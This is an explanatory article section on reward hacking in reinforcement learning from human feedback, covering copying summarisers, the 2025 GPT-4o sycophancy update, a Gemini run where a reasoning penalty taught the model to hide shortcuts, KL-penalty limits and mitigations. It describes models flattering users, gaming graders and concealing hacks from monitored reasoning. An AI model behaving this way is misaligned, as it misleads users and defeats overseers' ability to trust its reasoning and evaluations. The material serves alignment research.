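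Experiments that use a gold model in place of human labellers leave out the effects of careless labelling. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisers, trained on 60,000 human judgements, copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. By the researchers' own count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model that paraphrased more.

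Labellers preferred the trained model's copied summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. But a program that copied the first three sentences beat the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time, and narrowly beat the trained model as well. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that many labellers were probably checking mainly for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The reward model learned to favour copying as the labellers did, and the policy learned to copy. Asking the same labellers to evaluate the final summaries couldn't reveal the problem, because they judged them in the same way.

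The reversed reward sign described under "Replacing the environment's reward with a learned model" was a simpler fault, and anyone who read the output could have spotted it. A coherence check would have missed it because the text stayed fluent. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop a run that has gone wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the production line.

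#### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a publicly released GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

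The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time.

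A small change in the weight given to one part of the reward can reverse an update. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 1. If approval has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer totals 1.0 and the flattering one 0.9, so training favors the frank answer. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer's total rises to 1.1, and training favors it instead.

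Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good results. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had entered the reward, so it was unlikely to reveal the harm those ratings had done. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when evaluation and trial results are good.

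#### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning too.

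Such a penalty can teach a model to use a shortcut without mentioning it. In a group of four completions, an honest attempt that fails scores 0 and an honest success scores 1. The other two use a shortcut that the checker accepts. One discusses it openly and loses 0.6, which leaves 0.4, while the other doesn't mention it and keeps the full 1. The average is 0.6, so the advantages are −0.6, +0.4, −0.2 and +0.4, and the update reinforces the unmentioned shortcut as much as the honest success.

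Measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), fit this pattern. Over the course of the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 out of every 100 at the start to about 46 out of 126 at the end.

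In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Dragan and Popa cite this case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Once the result of any independent check enters the reward, the policy can likewise learn to pass the check without improving.

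### The limits of a KL penalty

The usual safeguard is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues varied this penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A higher penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty had higher reward-model scores but no better gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

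The finding makes sense because an excellent answer and one that exploits the reward model receive the same penalty if their probabilities have risen by the same factor.

#### The proof for heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the divergence very small doesn't always protect quality. Whether it does depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, the chance of a score above s eventually shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cs) for some positive c. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any such exponential.

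The proof describes a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference model but produces answers scoring above s slightly more often, with probability 10/s. These rare answers alone contribute at least 10 points to the average score. The table shows the policy's divergence from the reference model for a heavy tail, where the reference model's answers score above s with probability 1/s², and for a light tail, where the probability is e^(−s).

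| Score threshold s | Share of extreme answers | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 9.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.00 |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in score falls almost to zero with the heavy tail but stays at about 10 nats with the light tail. The inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' first limit leads to the same conclusion. It contains the average of e^(t × r) under the reference model. If the rewards are heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every positive t, so the inequality no longer limits the gain.

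In the last row, 99.99% of the answers are as good as the reference model's, and the rest may be nonsense that the reward model rates at 100,000, so the high average score doesn't show that quality has improved. If true quality is light-tailed, average quality can't rise much while the divergence is close to zero, however high the average score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They think a fixed target for the divergence would probably fail too, because the policy could raise its score more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

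#### Whether real errors are like this

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Random strings of tokens gave one ambiguous result, with a single outlier. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored only about 2.2 and that the Llama model would almost never produce. Using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

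Ordinary training would also have difficulty finding the policies in the proof. A policy gradient learns only from completions the policy has sampled, and in the table's last row the reference model exceeds the threshold once in 10 billion answers. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. The proof shows that a KL penalty offers no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a typical run will fail this way.

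Light-tailed errors don't guarantee real improvement either. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed with no upper bound. They add that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. A bonus for length, for example, rewards a feature that is linked to quality among ordinary answers but not among very long ones. Even without extreme scores, errors like this can produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

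Bounding the reward for each answer removes the catastrophic case. Changing the penalty is another option. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes the policy more for making very rare answers common. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the score can rise, even for some tails heavier than exponential, though the theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as the one in the table. The guarantee applies to the reward model's score, so the policy can still raise that score by exploiting ordinary errors such as the bonus for length.

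### Remedies

#### Stopping on an independent judge

A developer can save copies of the policy during the run, have a separate judge compare their answers with the original model's, and keep the copy that does best. If the formula for reinforcement learning holds, the chosen copy doesn't have to be exactly at the peak, because the curve is nearly flat there. The judge could be a group of people, a larger reward model trained on different comparisons, or a language model with its own instructions.

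The judge's mistakes have to differ from the reward model's. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers shared the reward model's mistakes, as did the users in OpenAI's trial. A language model that also favours long answers would rate a policy higher just for writing more, so the judge should compare answers of similar length, or the results should be corrected for length. Using the same judge to choose among many copies of the policy also mildly optimises for that judge's scores, so a final test needs new prompts and preferably another judge.

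Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't raise the peak. Developers can raise it by using a larger reward model, more comparisons, or new comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same total distance in k rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds, would add b × d × log k to the gain if each round behaved like the first, but they didn't test this.

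#### Several reward models

Reward models trained with different random seeds or data often disagree about unfamiliar text, so disagreement within an ensemble of them can serve as a warning. Suppose three models score one answer 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 and another 4.0, 3.5 and 0.3. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6 to 2.0. Under a cautious rule that counts only the lowest score, the first answer ranks higher, 1.9 to 0.3. A milder rule subtracts from the average a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

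*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such rules and scored the results with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had done. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence since then. Ensembles reduce reward hacking, but policies still exploit any feature that all the members overrate. If every member learned from comparisons in which longer answers won, they will all reward length, and their agreement will look like confidence. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed to train and run the reward model.

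#### Gradient regularisation

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose steering the policy towards regions where the reward model is more likely to be right. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the score. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting, and a slight change to the formatting would remove the effect. True quality should change more gradually. If two similar answers get very different scores, the reward model has probably misjudged at least one.

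Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective:

E[r] − γ × ‖∇J‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. When the gradient is large, a small change in the weights would change the expected score a lot, as on the slope of a sharp peak. Computing the exact derivative of this penalty would take a lot of computation, so the software computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives a good approximation of the derivative.

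Ackermann and colleagues report better results than with a KL penalty across several kinds of training. With a learned reward model, answers won more often in comparisons judged by GPT. On mathematics with rule-based rewards, the policy no longer concentrated on the points for formatting. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judging its solutions against the correct answers. Without regularisation, the gradient suddenly grew longer just as the policy began to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. With regularisation, accuracy kept improving. They also found that periodically replacing the reference model, as described under "Dropping the penalty", leads to flatter regions, which may be part of why it works.

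The theory assumes actions that vary continuously, such as the force of a push, so it applies to text only by analogy. Ackermann and colleagues also don't show that the method avoids flat regions where the reward model is wrong. A reward model that scores every answer slightly higher for each additional sentence has no sharp peak to avoid, so the method may do little to reduce the bias towards length.

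#### Robust advantage signs

Ono and colleagues focus on the sign of the advantage, because the sign determines whether the update makes a completion more or less likely. An error that turns +2 into +1 slows learning, but one that turns −0.1 into +0.1 reinforces a bad answer.

They estimate how easily each sign could flip. The final layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features, h, by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results. When the group's average score is the baseline, the advantage of completion j is therefore w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the group's features. The smallest change in w that could reverse its sign has length

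Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

The method, SignCert-PO, then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error to guard against. (This ε is unrelated to PPO's clipping range.)

| Advantage | Distance of features from the group average | Δ | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Factor at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The two completions have the same advantage, but the second has unusual features, so a smaller error in the weights could account for its high score. At ε = 0.2, the second completion's factor is negative, so the update makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. Ono and colleagues deliberately keep such negative factors. They set ε from the values of Δ in each batch, so ε adapts to the scale of the reward model.

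Researchers tested SignCert-PO on summarisation and general instructions, using Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. The comparison included Dr. GRPO without its correction, an ensemble and two other methods for limiting reward hacking. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, with a gold model as the judge. It needs only one reward model and no access to that model's training data, which helps developers who use a reward model made by someone else.

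The calculation covers only errors in the final layer. If the network's features don't distinguish a true statement from a confident falsehood, no change to the final weights will reveal the mistake. Like most of the work since 2022, the test relies on a gold model, so it can't show whether the method would have detected the problem when labellers reward copying or users reward flattery.

### What training may teach beyond the task

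All these remedies assume that the policy finds the reward model's errors by trial and error. Gao and colleagues also described an adversarial case, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

A policy could also learn a general habit of doing whatever its grader rewards, instead of what users or developers want. The two usually coincide, so developers can't detect the habit from ordinary behaviour. A model with this habit may do well on any test whose grader it can recognise, including one added as an independent check.

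More varied training would probably favour such a habit over narrow tricks, judging by a simple count of updates. If 10,000 updates cover 10 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind has about 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 100 kinds, it has only about 100, while a habit that works on every kind still has all 10,000.

Careful work is also rewarded on many kinds of task, so variety needn't favour pleasing the grader. Which behaviour is reinforced more should depend on how often the two receive different rewards, and we can't determine that by counting the tasks where each could be rewarded.
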